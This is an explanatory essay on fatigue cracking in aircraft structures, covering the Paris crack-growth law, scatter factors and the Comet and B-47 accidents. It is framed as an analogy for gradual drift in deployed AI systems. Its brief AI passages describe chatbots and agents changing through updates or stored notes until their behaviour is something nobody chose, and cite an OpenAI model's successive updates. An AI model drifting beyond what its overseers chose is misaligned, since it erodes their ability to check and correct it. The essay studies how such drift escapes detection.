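# Fatigue cracking and slow damage accumulation in aircraft structures, and what it suggests about drift in AI systems

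## How repeated small loads break metal

Metal fatigue is the cracking of metal under repeated loads, each too small to break the part by itself. Small cracks form, grow a little with each load, and stay hard to see for most of the time they are growing. Aircraft are particularly prone to fatigue because designers keep them light, which puts the metal under high stress, and because every flight bends the wings and pressurizes the cabin. The best-known example is the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, two of which broke up in the air in 1954. Later accidents also changed how engineers decide how long a part may fly and when to inspect it for cracks.

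AI systems raise a similar question. After release, a chatbot or software agent can change gradually, through updates or through notes it stores from its own work, until its overall behavior is something nobody chose. This is called drift. Whether methods built for cracked metal can help with drift depends on what they assume about cracks, so this section first explains how repeated loads cause cracking.

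AFGROW's handbook chapter *Historical Perspective on Structural Integrity in the USAF* describes some fifty years in which designers worked mainly from strength, before engineers treated fatigue as a separate problem. For the US Air Force, that approach proved inadequate with the Boeing B-47 bomber. The Air Force had accepted the B-47 in 1950 on the basis of a static test, in which engineers load an airframe once and see whether it holds. In late 1957 crews began flying it extensively at low altitude, where turbulence added to the loads, and practising a steep pull-up for releasing nuclear bombs. Between 13 March and 10 April 1958 fatigue destroyed four B-47s, two of them after fewer than 1,300 flight hours, as Wanhill, Molent and Barter recount in *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (2016).

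### From a sharp corner to a running crack

Stress is force divided by the area that carries it, usually measured in megapascals (MPa), or newtons per square millimetre. In a real part the stress is uneven because the load has to pass around holes, corners and notches, which raises the stress at their edges. At the rim of a round hole in a wide plate, the stress reaches three times the average. Fatigue cracks usually start at these local rises, which engineers call stress concentrations.

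Researchers in Melbourne mapped those places on whole wings, and by 1955 had tested more than 170 from surplus Mustang fighters. Aeronautical Research Laboratories' *Aircraft Structural Fatigue* (1977), the proceedings of a symposium on this work, identifies the structural features that cracked first, including sharp-cornered holes in otherwise evenly stressed panels. The weak spots lasted about as long as laboratory specimens with notches that multiplied the stress by 3.6 to 4.2.

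A crack is a sharper notch than any a designer would draw. Most of the part stretches under load and springs back, but in a tiny zone at the crack's tip the stress is high enough to make planes of atoms slide past one another. They do not slide back to where they were, so each cycle leaves the crack slightly longer. S. P. Lynch, who reviewed the mechanisms at the Melbourne symposium, concluded that cracks in many metals advance by this kind of sliding.

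Fatigue cracking can leave fine ridges on the fracture surface. Investigators measure the spacing of these ridges under a microscope to work out how fast the crack grew, sometimes years later. Wanhill and Koolloos used this method in *Fatigue and corrosion in aircraft pressure cabin lap splices* (2000), a study of the overlapping riveted joints that run along a fuselage. The cracks they examined grew by more than a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre per flight.

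As the crack lengthens, it reduces the part's residual strength, which is the load the part can still carry with a given amount of damage. At the critical crack length, an ordinary load is enough to drive the crack through the rest of the part without further cycling.

In a 1970s test, a Mirage fighter wing failed "catastrophically and without warning" after 35,000 simulated flights. Investigators used the fracture surface to trace the fatal crack's growth backwards, and found that it had been in the main spar for more than half of that time. There were eight other cracks in bolt holes, so the wing would soon have failed somewhere else without that one. A separate crack in the skin of the fuel tank had appeared about a quarter of the way through the wing's life, and in service the leaking fuel would have been a warning.

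### Cycles to failure, and scatter

Engineers traditionally record fatigue data on an S–N curve, which plots stress against the number of cycles to failure. Each test piece gives one point. The points slope downward because test pieces last for more cycles at lower stress, and the number of cycles rises so steeply that engineers plot it on a logarithmic scale.

*7075-T6 and 2024-T351 Aluminum Alloy Fatigue Crack Growth Rate Data*, a set of NASA measurements by Forth, Wright and Johnston (2005), includes tests in which they repeatedly pulled on three strips cut from one aluminium sheet, each with a 20 mm slot machined in the middle. The strip with a peak stress of about 83 MPa was close to failure at 18,000 cycles, and the one at about 59 MPa was close to failure at 39,000. At about 30 MPa, the crack was still growing steadily after 330,000 cycles. Permanently stretching the unslotted metal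 with a single pull would have taken 524 MPa.

Tests on small specimens can overestimate how long a full structure will last, though. The Melbourne group also tested fourteen wings from Boomerang fighters. At loads around 40% of the design maximum, the wings lasted one-twentieth as long as expected from published figures for riveted joints.

Parts built to the same drawing and loaded alike still vary in how long they last, and this spread is called scatter. It makes an S–N plot a band of dots, and a fleet operator cares about the parts that fail earliest. FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), guidance from the US aviation regulator, treats the life of a single test article as the average life. If so, about half the fleet would crack sooner. For a part with a fixed retirement age, the manufacturer therefore divides the number of test cycles by a scatter factor,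 with 3.0 as the base value, so a part that lasts 60,000 cycles in the test is retired at 20,000. The factor can go up or down with the number of specimens, the severity of the test loads and the known variability of the material. It may not go below 3.0 unless the manufacturer can show that the test article and the production process are representative.

A safety factor does not account for a fault that the test article did not have. In November 1990, a Macchi MB-326H trainer of the Royal Australian Air Force lost a wing at about 70% of its approved life. Wanhill and colleagues trace the crack to a bolt hole where the drill had gone through a flange it should have stopped short of. The air force then took other wings apart, found cracks growing from normally drilled holes as well, and halved the life for the whole fleet.

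### Why cabins age by flights

A pressurised cabin takes its main load once per flight, as it inflates on the climb and deflates on the descent. A ten-hour flight and a forty-minute flight therefore cause about the same fatigue damage if both reach the same pressure difference. Engineers count each as one flight cycle.

Wings are different because turbulence loads them throughout a flight. H. A. Wills, who headed the Australian structures group, estimated in 1947 from hypothetical data that vertical gusts of about 12 feet per second would do the most total damage to a wing. Stronger gusts do more damage each time but occur less often, and he thought he could ignore gusts below about 6 feet per second.

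A single age for the whole aircraft is not much use, because flight hours, landings and cabin pressurisations fatigue different parts. The US Air Force's 1972 standard, which AFGROW reproduces, set a separate requirement for each. A medium or heavy cargo aircraft had to last 50,000 flight hours, 25,000 landings and 15,000 pressurisations, while a primary trainer had to last 15,000 hours, 40,000 landings and 15,000 pressurisations. The trainer's required flight hours were under a third of the cargo aircraft's, but its cabin had to withstand as many pressurisations and its landing gear 60% more landings.

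### Three ways to design against it

In a safe-life design, engineers retire a part at a fixed age, before they expect it to crack. The method does not rely on inspections, and it gives no protection against a part that cracks early.

In a fail-safe design, the remaining structure carries the load after one element breaks, but someone still has to find the broken element before the rest fails.

In a damage-tolerant design, engineers assume that cracks exist and calculate how fast they would grow. They then schedule inspections to find the cracks before they become critical.

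### The growth law

A damage-tolerant design needs a number for how fast a crack grows. The calculation rests on the stress intensity, K, which measures how severe the stress is around the tip of a crack:

K = Yσ√(πa)

Here σ is the stress far from the crack, in MPa, and a is the crack length in metres, measured from the middle to one tip if the crack has two tips. Y is a dimensionless number that depends on the shape of the part and the crack, and it equals 1 for a crack in the middle of a very wide plate. K is in MPa√m. A crack grows rapidly once K reaches the material's fracture toughness, written Kc below.

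Around 1961 Paul Paris and colleagues proposed that K also governs slow growth, well before fracture. AFGROW's *Application to Sub-critical Crack Growth*, another chapter of the same handbook, describes a test of this idea. Experimenters pulled one plate from its far ends, and its crack sped up as it lengthened. They forced the crack in a second plate open from inside, as a wedge would, and it slowed down, because under this kind of loading K falls as the crack gets longer. The two cracks grew very differently over time, but their growth rates fall on the same curve when plotted against the range of K in each cycle.

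Over the middle of that curve a power law fits well, and engineers call it the Paris law:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

N is the number of cycles, so da/dN is the growth per cycle. ΔK is the difference between the highest and lowest K in one cycle, which is YΔσ√(πa) for a stress range Δσ. C and m are constants that laboratories measure for each material. Experimenters see no growth below a threshold value of ΔK. Growth is faster than the law predicts as K approaches the fracture toughness.

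To get a life out of this, engineers turn the law upside down and add up the cycles that each small step of growth takes, from a starting length a₀ to the critical length a₁:

N = ∫ da / [C(YΔσ√(πa))^m]

With m = 3 the crack length enters as a to the power 3/2, and the integral is

N = 2 / [C(YΔσ√π)³] × (1/√a₀ − 1/√a₁)

The critical length follows from setting K equal to Kc at the peak stress σmax:

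a₁ = (1/π) × (Kc / Yσmax)²

### One crack, worked through

For example, a wide plate with Y = 1 carries a stress that cycles between 0 and 100 MPa. It has C = 1×10⁻¹⁰ (for growth in metres per cycle and ΔK in MPa√m), a fracture toughness of 35 MPa√m and a crack that starts at 1 mm. The critical length is (0.35)²/π metres, or about 39 mm. The first factor in the life formula is about 3,592, and the bracket is 31.62 − 5.06 = 26.56. Their product is a life of about 95,000 cycles.

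| Crack length | Growth per cycle | Cycles so far | Share of life used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0.018 thousandths of a mm | 0 | 0% |
| 3 mm | 0.09 thousandths of a mm | 48,000 | 50% |
| 10 mm | 0.56 thousandths of a mm | 78,000 | 81% |
| 20 mm | 1.6 thousandths of a mm | 88,000 | 92% |
| 39 mm | 4.3 thousandths of a mm | 95,000 | 100% |

The crack takes half of the fatigue life to grow from 1 mm to 3 mm, and less than a fifth to grow the last 29 mm. At six flights a day, with one cycle per flight, the whole process would take about 43 years, and the crack would be shorter than 3 mm for more than 20 of them.

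Raising the peak stress by 20%, to 120 MPa, cuts the life by 44%, to about 53,000 cycles. Most of the loss occurs because the crack growth rate rises with the cube of the stress. The rest occurs because the critical crack length falls to 27 mm.

The starting length also matters a great deal. If the crack begins at 0.5 mm instead of 1 mm, the life rises by about half, to 142,000 cycles. Doubling the metal's toughness lets the crack grow longer before the metal breaks, but this adds only about 10% to the life because the crack is growing so fast by then.

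These constants are illustrative, and some real metal cracks faster. The NASA strips cracked about one and a half times as fast as the example at the example's starting ΔK, and about four times as fast near its end. Crack growth in the strips also accelerated. In the most lightly loaded strip, the first 4 mm of growth at each end of the slot took about 222,000 cycles, and the next 13 mm took about 112,000.

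### Where the law gives out

Most of the calculated life passes while the crack is short, when the growth law is least reliable. Laboratories mostly fit C and m to cracks several millimetres long. A crack well under half a millimetre long is about the same size as the features around it, and its growth depends on how well the hole was drilled, how tightly the rivet fits, whether the surfaces rub and how the metal's crystals are oriented. Cook (1992), in *The Growth of Short Fatigue Cracks in an Aluminium Alloy*, tested 2024-T3, a common fuselage alloy. In most cases the short cracks grew faster than long ones at the same nominal ΔK, and they also grew below the ΔK threshold for long cracks. Engineers who extrapolate the long-crack law back to a tiny starting flaw can therefore overestimate the life.

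Short cracks do not always grow differently from long ones. Wanhill and Koolloos expected no difference in their cabin joints, because even the smallest cracks they measured were already growing quickly. They found instead that the constants in the crack growth equation shift. In their joints the exponent m was 7.1. A 10% rise in stress speeds up growth by a third when m is 3, but nearly doubles it when m is 7.1.

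The law also doesn't cover the time before there is a crack to grow. *Practical investigation of aircraft pressure cabin MSD and corrosion* (MSD is multiple-site damage, many small cracks in one structural element), by Wanhill, Hattenberg and colleagues (2001), puts this period at up to 75% of total life in some cabin joints, but the estimates vary widely between aircraft. In a BAC 1-11, a British short-haul jet, regular growth began after roughly 47,000 to 56,000 of its 75,158 flights. In a fuselage test on a Boeing 747, it began after 5,000 to 15,000 of 60,000 simulated flights, at most a quarter of the total. In high-performance military aircraft, growth can start almost at once from flaws smaller than 0.1 mm.

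Schijve (1994), in *Fatigue life until small cracks in aircraft structures*, held that cracks start very early even in riveted cabin joints. Much of the apparent contradiction with the Dutch team's findings is probably a difference in definition. The Dutch team counted a crack as started only when it was growing steadily through the alloy itself. Cracks in these joints tend to begin in the thin protective layer on top, so a microscopic crack could exist for years without meeting their definition.

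Wanhill and Koolloos thought the quiet period mattered, even though assuming a crack from the first flight seems cautious. An analyst can choose a fictitious starting flaw so that the growth law reproduces the total life of one tested joint. But the quiet period and the growth period probably respond differently to stress, so the same flaw may predict the wrong life for another joint, or for the same joint at a higher load. Wanhill and Koolloos preferred models fitted to cracks from real aircraft and full-size tests.

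The simple law also leaves out the order of the loads. In the Mustang tests, starting with one very high load, at least 85% of what would break the wing, could lengthen the wing's fatigue life considerably.

### What "sub-threshold" can mean

People often describe fatigue as damage from sub-threshold loads. The phrase has at least three meanings, and they lead to different conclusions.

"Sub-threshold" can mean below the strength of the part. Every load in the worked example is below that strength, and the plate still breaks. This is the relevant meaning for the B-47 and the Comet, where the issue is how well a strength test can predict service life, and for an AI system that passes its tests at release and then keeps changing.

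It can also mean below the stress intensity at which a crack grows, and such loads are harmless, at least to a long crack. If the threshold were 2 MPa√m, the 100 MPa cycle in the example would not grow any crack shorter than about 0.13 mm. Engineers depend on this when they leave small loads out of a fatigue test to save time, which the FAA guidance permits for cycles that do no damage. Wills depended on something like it when he set aside the weakest gusts. Cook's short cracks are a reason for caution. For AI, the corresponding question is whether some changes are small enough to have no lasting effect, or whether all of them add up. This question applies most directly to agents that store notes from past work and read them later.

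The last sense of "small" is too small for an inspector to detect. US Air Force rules from 1974 required designers to assume that a surface crack 6.35 mm deep could remain in a part after a special inspection in service. The crack in the worked example reaches that depth after 72% of its life, leaving about 27,000 cycles in which to find it, which limits the interval between inspections. Detection is the central issue for the F-111 bomber that lost a wing in 1969, the Boeing 707 that lost part of its tail in 1977, Aloha Airlines Flight 243 in 1988 and UPS Flight 2976 in 2025. This sense also applies to GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that changed through successive updates up to April 2025, where the question is what the company's checks on each update could detect.

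## The Comet accidents of 1954 and the test that overstated the cabin's life

The Comet entered passenger service on 2 May 1952. For its jet engines to be economical, it had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, and de Havilland had to keep the structure as light as it could. The cabin pressure exceeded the pressure outside by 8.25 pounds per square inch (57 kilopascals), about 50% more than usual, and the cabin's aluminium skin was less than a millimetre thick.

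Most of the evidence about the two break-ups of 1954 comes from the *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955). Lord Cohen, a senior judge, and three technical assessors examined both accidents for the inquiry.

### Two losses three months apart

On 10 January 1954 G-ALYP, the Comet that had flown the first passenger service, left Rome for London with 35 people aboard. About twenty minutes later, near 27,000 feet, its crew's radio message to another aircraft broke off mid-sentence. The Comet fell into the sea off Elba, killing everyone aboard. The aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights.

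The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet services and set up a committee under Charles Abell, one of its engineering managers, to look for possible causes. Most of the wreckage was still on the seabed. The committee considered vibration of the control surfaces, gusts, faulty controls, fatigue, a burst window and engine fire, and thought fire was the most likely cause. It considered fatigue mainly in the wing, because a prototype's wing had recently cracked under test after the equivalent of about 6,700 flying hours. Abell told the Court that cabin fatigue had seemed much less likely because the load on a cabin changes much less often than the load on a wing.

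BOAC made many modifications. The Air Safety Board, which advised the minister, acknowledged that nobody had found a satisfactory cause, but saw no reason to restrict the aircraft once the changes were complete. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March.

Sixteen days later, on 8 April, G-ALYY broke up near Naples while climbing towards 35,000 feet on its way from Rome to Cairo. All 21 people aboard died. This Comet had made only 900 pressurised flights. BOAC stopped flying the type at once, and within days the government withdrew its certificate of airworthiness.

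### Why de Havilland trusted the cabin

British rules set the required strength of a cabin in multiples of its working pressure, P. The cabin had to show no permanent deformation at 1⅓P, and the metal could reach its ultimate strength at 2P. De Havilland went further, designing for 2½P and testing to 2P. It built two cabin sections to test, a front one 26 feet long and a centre one 24 feet long.

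Its engineers had two reasons. They wanted a wide margin against a window or door blowing out, which experience had shown to be a serious risk. They also believed that a cabin which survived 2P undamaged would never fail from fatigue at P. The Air Registration Board, which wrote the airworthiness rules, shared this belief.

This makes some sense, because metal lasts for more cycles when the stress is a smaller fraction of its strength. But the number of cycles depends on the stress at the worst point, which nobody had measured on the Comet.

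Engineers began to doubt the rule around mid-1952. Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, sat on a military committee that was drafting a repeated-pressure test for transport aircraft. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed one for airliners that would require a cabin to withstand 15,000 applications of 1¼P. The 15,000 applications represented the flights in an aircraft's life, and the extra quarter of pressure allowed for scatter.

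De Havilland resumed testing its front test section in July. The company had already pressurised it about 2,000 times to slightly above P, and to much higher pressures in the strength tests. It now applied P about 16,000 more times. In September, after 18,000 pressurisations in all, the skin failed at the corner of a window from fatigue that began at a small defect. De Havilland wanted the cabin to last 10,000 flights, or about ten years, and in July no Comet had made more than about 800. The company took the result as proof of an ample margin.

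A larger safety factor would not have exposed the problem. Dividing the 18,000 cycles by 3, today's base scatter factor, would have given a retirement limit of 6,000 flights, but G-ALYP broke up at little more than a fifth of that.

### A whole cabin in a water tank

After the second accident, the government gave the investigation to the Royal Aircraft Establishment, its research centre at Farnborough. On 18 April the director, Sir Arnold Hall, decided to pressurise a complete cabin repeatedly, as one of several lines of inquiry. The two aircraft had failed in similar circumstances, near the top of the climb, and the modifications after Elba seemed to have ruled out many other causes.

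Engineers test pressure vessels with water because it hardly compresses. A Comet cabin full of air would have burst like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence of where the failure began. The Farnborough team submerged the fuselage of G-ALYU, which had made 1,230 pressurised flights in service, so that the water outside supported the weight of the water inside. They pumped more water in and let it out, bending the wings in each cycle to imitate gusts. About every 1,000 cycles they raised the pressure to 11 pounds per square inch, or 1⅓P, as BOAC did when checking cabins in service.

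The cabin failed in June after about 1,830 cycles in the tank, for a total of about 3,060 real and simulated flights. (A caption in the Court's report gives 3,057.) The skin tore from the corner of an escape hatch on the left side. This happened during one of the higher-pressure checks, but the Court thought a few more ordinary cycles would have caused it too. Algae in the water had discoloured part of the broken edge, so the crack must have been open for several cycles before the skin tore.

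The tank test left out engine vibration and the loads of take-off and landing. Percy Walker, who headed Farnborough's structures department, suggested that 3,060 flights in the tank might correspond to about 2,500 in service. That was still two to three times as many flights as the crashed aircraft had made.

Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, found this hard to accept. He argued that two fatigue failures at around 1,000 flights were improbable if the average life was about 3,000. Walker attributed the difference to scatter in fatigue life. The three cabins had lasted 900, 1,290 and 3,060 flights, a range of a little over 3 to 1, and experience suggested a range of at least 9 to 1 for structures under such high stress. No one could tell from a single test whether G-ALYU was a weak cabin or a strong one. A limit of one third of its life, or 1,020 flights, would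 have retired G-ALYP in time, but G-ALYY failed at 900.

Tye could not suggest another cause. He agreed that the tank test showed fatigue was possible, and that it would become the most probable cause if investigators could rule out all the others.

The wreckage provided stronger evidence. Farnborough staff built wooden models to break where they thought the Comet had, dropped them from a balloon, and compared the way their pieces fell with the damage to the real pieces. They then widened the search along the flight path. In August an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole. Paint marks and scratches left by the cabin ran across both wings in a pattern that made sense only if the wings were still whole when the cabin burst.

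One witness, Bruno Jablonsky, an engineer who worked with wooden propellers, instead blamed the adhesive that held the skin to the stiffeners inside it. He argued that on a fast climb the skin could become 60 or 70°C colder than the stiffeners and shrink enough to break the bond. Measurements in steady flight found a difference of about 10°C. Jablonsky objected that the difference could be greater in a climb, and the Court saw some merit in this objection. It rejected his theory mainly because the same adhesive had held up well in other de Havilland aircraft, and in G-ALYU after more than 3,500 hours of flying.

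The Court found without hesitation that fatigue had burst G-ALYP's cabin. G-ALYY lay in more than 3,000 feet of water, and there was almost no wreckage to examine. The Court said only that the same cause was "at least possible" for that aircraft.

### Two stress figures that do not compare

De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch (193 MPa) near the window corners, less than half the metal's ultimate strength of about 65,000. After de Havilland repaired G-ALYU, the Farnborough engineers attached strain gauges, which measure how far the metal stretches, as close as they could to the corners. From the readings they estimated a stress of 43,000 (296 MPa) at the very edge under normal pressure. Other flight loads raised it to 45,700, or 70% of the ultimate strength.

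De Havilland's stress figure was more than a third lower than Farnborough's, but the Court's assessors called a direct comparison "misleading". De Havilland's figure was an average over two or three inches of skin, and Farnborough's was the peak at one point, so both could be correct. De Havilland wanted to design a test section and then see whether it held, and the average was good enough for that. It was a poor guide to fatigue life, because cracks start where the stress is highest. The assessors did conclude that the peak was far higher than de Havilland had suspected.

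De Havilland had good reason to dispute the larger figure. If the stress at the edge was 43,000 at P, it should have been 86,000 at 2P, about 30% more than the metal can bear, yet the test section had survived 2P.

### How the strength test changed the metal

The assessors replied that the alloy stretches before it breaks, which also helps to explain why the test section lasted so long.

As the pressure rises towards 2P, the metal at the corner starts to stretch permanently, though by far too little to see. Its stress then rises very little, and the skin around it takes more of the load. When the pressure comes off, most of the skin returns to its original size, but the corner is now slightly too long for its space, so the surrounding metal squeezes it. The next pressurisation has to undo this compression before it can put the corner into tension, so the peak stress there is lower than in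 a new cabin.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) lists the properties of the Comet's skin alloy, which began to stretch permanently at about 45,000 pounds per square inch. If the stress at the corner stops rising there, releasing the pressure from 2P takes away the full 86,000 and leaves the corner with about 41,000 of compression. The next normal flight adds 43,000, so the corner reaches only about 2,000 of tension.

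In a new cabin, the stress at the same corner would go from 0 to 43,000 on every flight. The stress changes by the same amount in both cabins, but a crack grows mainly while tension holds it open, and the overloaded section would be in tension for only a small part of each cycle. Real metal hardens as it stretches, so the true figures would be less extreme. On the same assumptions, a check at 1⅓P leaves about 12,000 of compression, so Comets in service had some of this protection, but much less than the overloaded section.

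The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, in the agency's library of accident lessons, calls the process cold-working and describes it as a change in the material, while the Court's assessors emphasised the redistribution of stress. On either account, de Havilland ran its fatigue test on a section that was physically different from the cabins carrying passengers. G-ALYU had never been pressurised above 1⅓P, whereas the test section had been taken to 2P. The Court's report is inconsistent about the details of that earlier loading. One passage gives about 30 applications of between P and 2P, and another gives two of 2P and nearly twenty of lower pressures.

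Harper, of de Havilland, told the Court he had known that an overload might lengthen the section's life. He had judged that 18,000 cycles gave the fleet such a large margin that the effect made no difference, and the Court thought this reasonable given what engineers knew then. But Harper had no measurement of the effect, so he could not have known how much of the 18,000 to discount.

The Court called the overloads "at any rate a partial explanation" and said there could be no direct proof. The test section also differed from a real cabin in other ways. It lacked some of its windows, and de Havilland had closed its open end with a stiff bulkhead, close to the windows that mattered. The assessors knew that the bulkhead altered the stresses nearby, but could not tell whether it made the structure stronger or weaker. Ordinary scatter may also have contributed, since 18,000 is about six times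 3,060 and Walker expected lives to vary by a factor of at least nine.

### A second cabin, under pressure alone

Atkinson and his co-authors later did a similar test at Farnborough on another Comet, G-ALYR, which had made 747 pressurised flights. This time the engineers applied only cabin pressure, and they repaired each window when a crack seemed about to spread rapidly, so that the test could continue. They watched the cracks through an upside-down periscope.

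The team saw the first crack at 5,248 cycles, when it was 0.2 inches (5 mm) long. At 6,042 cycles it was more than 6 inches long and about to spread rapidly. By the end, after 11,319 cycles including the service flights, sixteen corners had cracked at nine windows and two escape hatches.

| Cabin | Loads | Pressurisations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front test section, 1953 | Pressure, after overloads to 2P | About 18,000 | Failed at a window corner |
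| G-ALYR | Service, then pressure only | 6,042 | First crack about to run |
| G-ALYU | Service, then pressure and wing loads | About 3,060 | Failed at an escape hatch |
| G-ALYP | Service | 1,290 | Broke up from cabin fatigue |
| G-ALYY | Service | 900 | Broke up, cause not proved |

G-ALYR is a fairer comparison for de Havilland's 1953 test than G-ALYU, because both the 1953 section and G-ALYR were tested with pressure alone. The 1953 section lasted about three times as long as G-ALYR, which lasted about twice as long as G-ALYU. The lack of wing loads in the 1953 test therefore probably explains part of the gap between that section's 18,000 cycles and G-ALYU's 3,060, leaving a factor of about three to be explained by the overloads, the bulkhead and scatter. These proportions are rough because they come from only one cabin of each kind.

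Atkinson and colleagues similarly concluded that the simplifications that make full-scale tests practical tend to lengthen the measured fatigue life, so engineers should reproduce the real loads as closely as they can and then allow for what they have left out.

The test also showed how little time an inspector would have had. By the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long, about 90% of its life had gone, compared with 72% in the worked example in the previous section. The engineers at Farnborough had stripped off the paint and knew which corners to watch, and they doubted that anyone would find such short cracks in normal service.

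Cracks probably grew faster in service, too. The team compared its results with a crack at a window in G-ALYU, where the loads were more realistic, and found that it had grown two to six times as fast. This estimate rests on a single crack. The first crack in G-ALYR began to run 794 cycles after it was discovered, which at the faster rates would be about 130 to 400 flights. G-ALYP was making around 60 flights a month, so inspectors would have had roughly two to six months to find such a crack. Atkinson and colleagues thought finding one would need special procedures, and suggested partly pressurising the fuselage during inspections to pull the cracks open.

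### The bolt hole and the "square windows"

The Comet's passenger windows were rectangles, 16.6 inches wide and 14 inches high, with corners rounded to a radius of 3 inches. Even so, the usual explanation for the accidents is that the windows were square. The FAA calls them "squarish" in its account and traces the high stresses to their shape.

*Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, points out that G-ALYP's failure also began away from the passenger windows, at an opening in the roof for a radio direction-finding aerial. The Court thought the most probable starting point was a bolt hole near one corner of this opening. A small crack from manufacture lay near the opposite corner. Workers had drilled holes at its ends to stop it spreading, and no witness could identify any fatigue there.

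The popular story is still partly right. The Court held that the fundamental cause was too much stress around the corners of windows and other openings, and the 1953 section did fail at a window. But rounder windows would not have been enough. The cracks in G-ALYR all started at holes for the rivets that attached a reinforcing frame, even though the stress was about twice as high at the window's edge as at the outer row of rivets. Each hole had a sharp countersunk edge, which Atkinson and colleagues thought might roughly triple the stress around the hole. De Havilland's Comet 2 had rounded windows, but photographs in the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* show that cracks in a test fuselage also started at rivet holes.

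High stress alone does not explain where G-ALYP failed or why it failed so early. In G-ALYR, the roof openings had no fatigue cracks after 11,319 cycles. The stress at their edges was around 34,000 pounds per square inch, compared with almost 48,000 at the worst window corner. G-ALYP broke at a roof opening after about a ninth as many flights, which suggests that something was wrong with that hole.

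Withey, a metallurgist at the University of Birmingham, identified a likely fault in his lecture *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters* (2019). He examined a replica of the fracture surface under an electron microscope and found a defect running about 1.5 mm from the bolt hole. The crack that grew from it lay beneath a reinforcing plate, where nobody could have seen it. Withey used the tank measurements to fit the Paris law to the Comet's skin, with an exponent of 5. For a crack growing from 1.5 mm to 165 mm at a stress of 128 MPa, he calculated a life of 1,272 flights, compared with the actual 1,290.

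The match depends heavily on the assumed stress and starting flaw size. Withey used a stress calculated from the cabin's dimensions, but investigators at Farnborough had measured a general level of about 69 MPa. With an exponent of 5, using the measured stress in his equation raises the life to about 28,000 flights. The starting size matters even more. *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I* (Withey, 1997) put the original defect at about 0.1 mm, which gives some 74,000 flights in the 2019 equation. The calculation shows that a flaw of about a millimetre could have made the cabin fail this early, but it cannot confirm the flaw's size to within a few per cent.

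His equation is more useful for explaining why pressure tests in service gave no warning. G-ALYP passed a test at 1⅓P on 11 November 1953, two months before it broke up, and G-ALYY passed one seven weeks before its loss. G-ALYP flew another 474 hours after the test, or about 165 flights at its average flight length. On Withey's figures, the crack would have been roughly 6 mm long in November. It would have needed to be more than 90 mm long to burst the cabin at 1⅓P, and a cabin with a crack just short of that would have lasted only one or two more ordinary flights. Passing the test therefore gave almost no assurance that a cabin would last the following months.

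### No blame, and a different kind of design

The Court found that no one's negligence or wrongful act had caused the loss of G-ALYP. De Havilland had followed what was then good engineering practice and could not be blamed for relying on the strength test or for using few strain gauges. The Court also cleared those who had let the Comet fly again in March. At that point there had been only one unexplained accident, and no country routinely grounded a type for that.

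These findings about people's conduct rest on what was known at the time, and on most points they seem fair. The weakest decision seems to be the choice of test pressure in 1953. A month before de Havilland began its test, the Air Registration Board had proposed 15,000 cycles at 1¼P. This was not yet a rule, and the company used P. If crack growth rises with the fifth power of stress, as Withey estimated, each cycle at 1¼P does about three times as much damage as one at P. The same section might then have failed at around 6,000 cycles, well short of the proposed standard, even with the benefit of its overloads. This estimate is crude because it ignores how the extra pressure would have altered the compression at the corners.

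The first changes were to testing. The Air Registration Board told the Court that it would require at least two airframes of each new type, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. In July 1956 the British rules went further, requiring a repeated-loading test on a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work", according to the FAA account. De Havilland promised to use thicker skin and redesign the openings so that an ordinary rivet hole or a small accidental crack would no longer be dangerous. The redesigned Comet 4 entered airline service in October 1958.

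Safe-life design, the method de Havilland had used, remained difficult even with better tests. If cabins can differ in life by 9 to 1, a single test specimen may be one of the strongest. Dividing G-ALYU's 3,060 flights by nine to allow for this gives a safe life of only 340 flights, or less than six months of service. Wanhill and colleagues say the industry moved away from the method for most of the airliner's structure because it could not guarantee safety without lives too short to be economic. Landing gear was the main exception, because its high-strength steel parts are hard to design any other way.

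In the late 1950s manufacturers adopted fail-safe design instead. They still aimed for a long life without cracks, but the structure also had to tolerate damage large enough for inspectors to find easily. Boeing designed the 707 this way.

In a 1987 analysis described by Wanhill and colleagues, Swift calculated how long a crack the Comet's shell could have tolerated. The frames, hoops that ran around the fuselage every 21 inches, had notches to let the lengthwise stiffeners through. A crack midway between two rows of notches could have crossed one or even two whole bays between frames without bursting the cabin, and it would have been easy to see. But along a row of notches, the shell could not have withstood a crack even one bay long. Stopping such a crack would have required continuous straps around the fuselage.

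The cracks in G-ALYR had behaved much as this would suggest. The frame had no effect on the cracks where only bolts joined it to the skin, but it slowed them where there was also a row of rivets. One crack that ran into a rivet hole stayed there for more than 1,800 cycles.

Fail-safe design still depended on inspection, and its early rules did not require a full-scale fatigue test like the one that had revealed the weakness of the Comet's cabin. Manufacturers could use calculations and smaller tests to show that the remaining structure would hold after a part failed, but on a Boeing 707 in 1977 it did not.

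## The F-111 crash of 1969 and the rule that new parts may already be cracked

While airliner manufacturers turned to fail-safe design, the US Air Force responded to its B-47 losses of 1958 by relying on better fatigue tests. The B-47 was central to the American nuclear force, with more than 2,000 built. After the four losses described in the first section, a fifth bomber broke up on 15 April. Wanhill and colleagues attribute that crash to overload, but Negaard (1980), in *The History of the Aircraft Structural Integrity Program*, counts it as a fatigue failure and blames one of the earlier crashes on a pilot who pulled up too hard.

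The Air Force could not ground the fleet for long, so it restricted the bombers' speed, weight and manoeuvres, and spent $62 million on inspecting and reinforcing 1,622 of them. Boeing, Douglas and the government laboratory at Langley each put a B-47 through repeated loads to see where it would crack. The wing seemed to be the critical part, but about a month into the testing, Boeing's aircraft broke at two beams along the top of the fuselage, after only 1,275 simulated flight hours. No one had identified that weak spot by analysis. Inspectors soon found cracks in the same beams on a B-47 in service.

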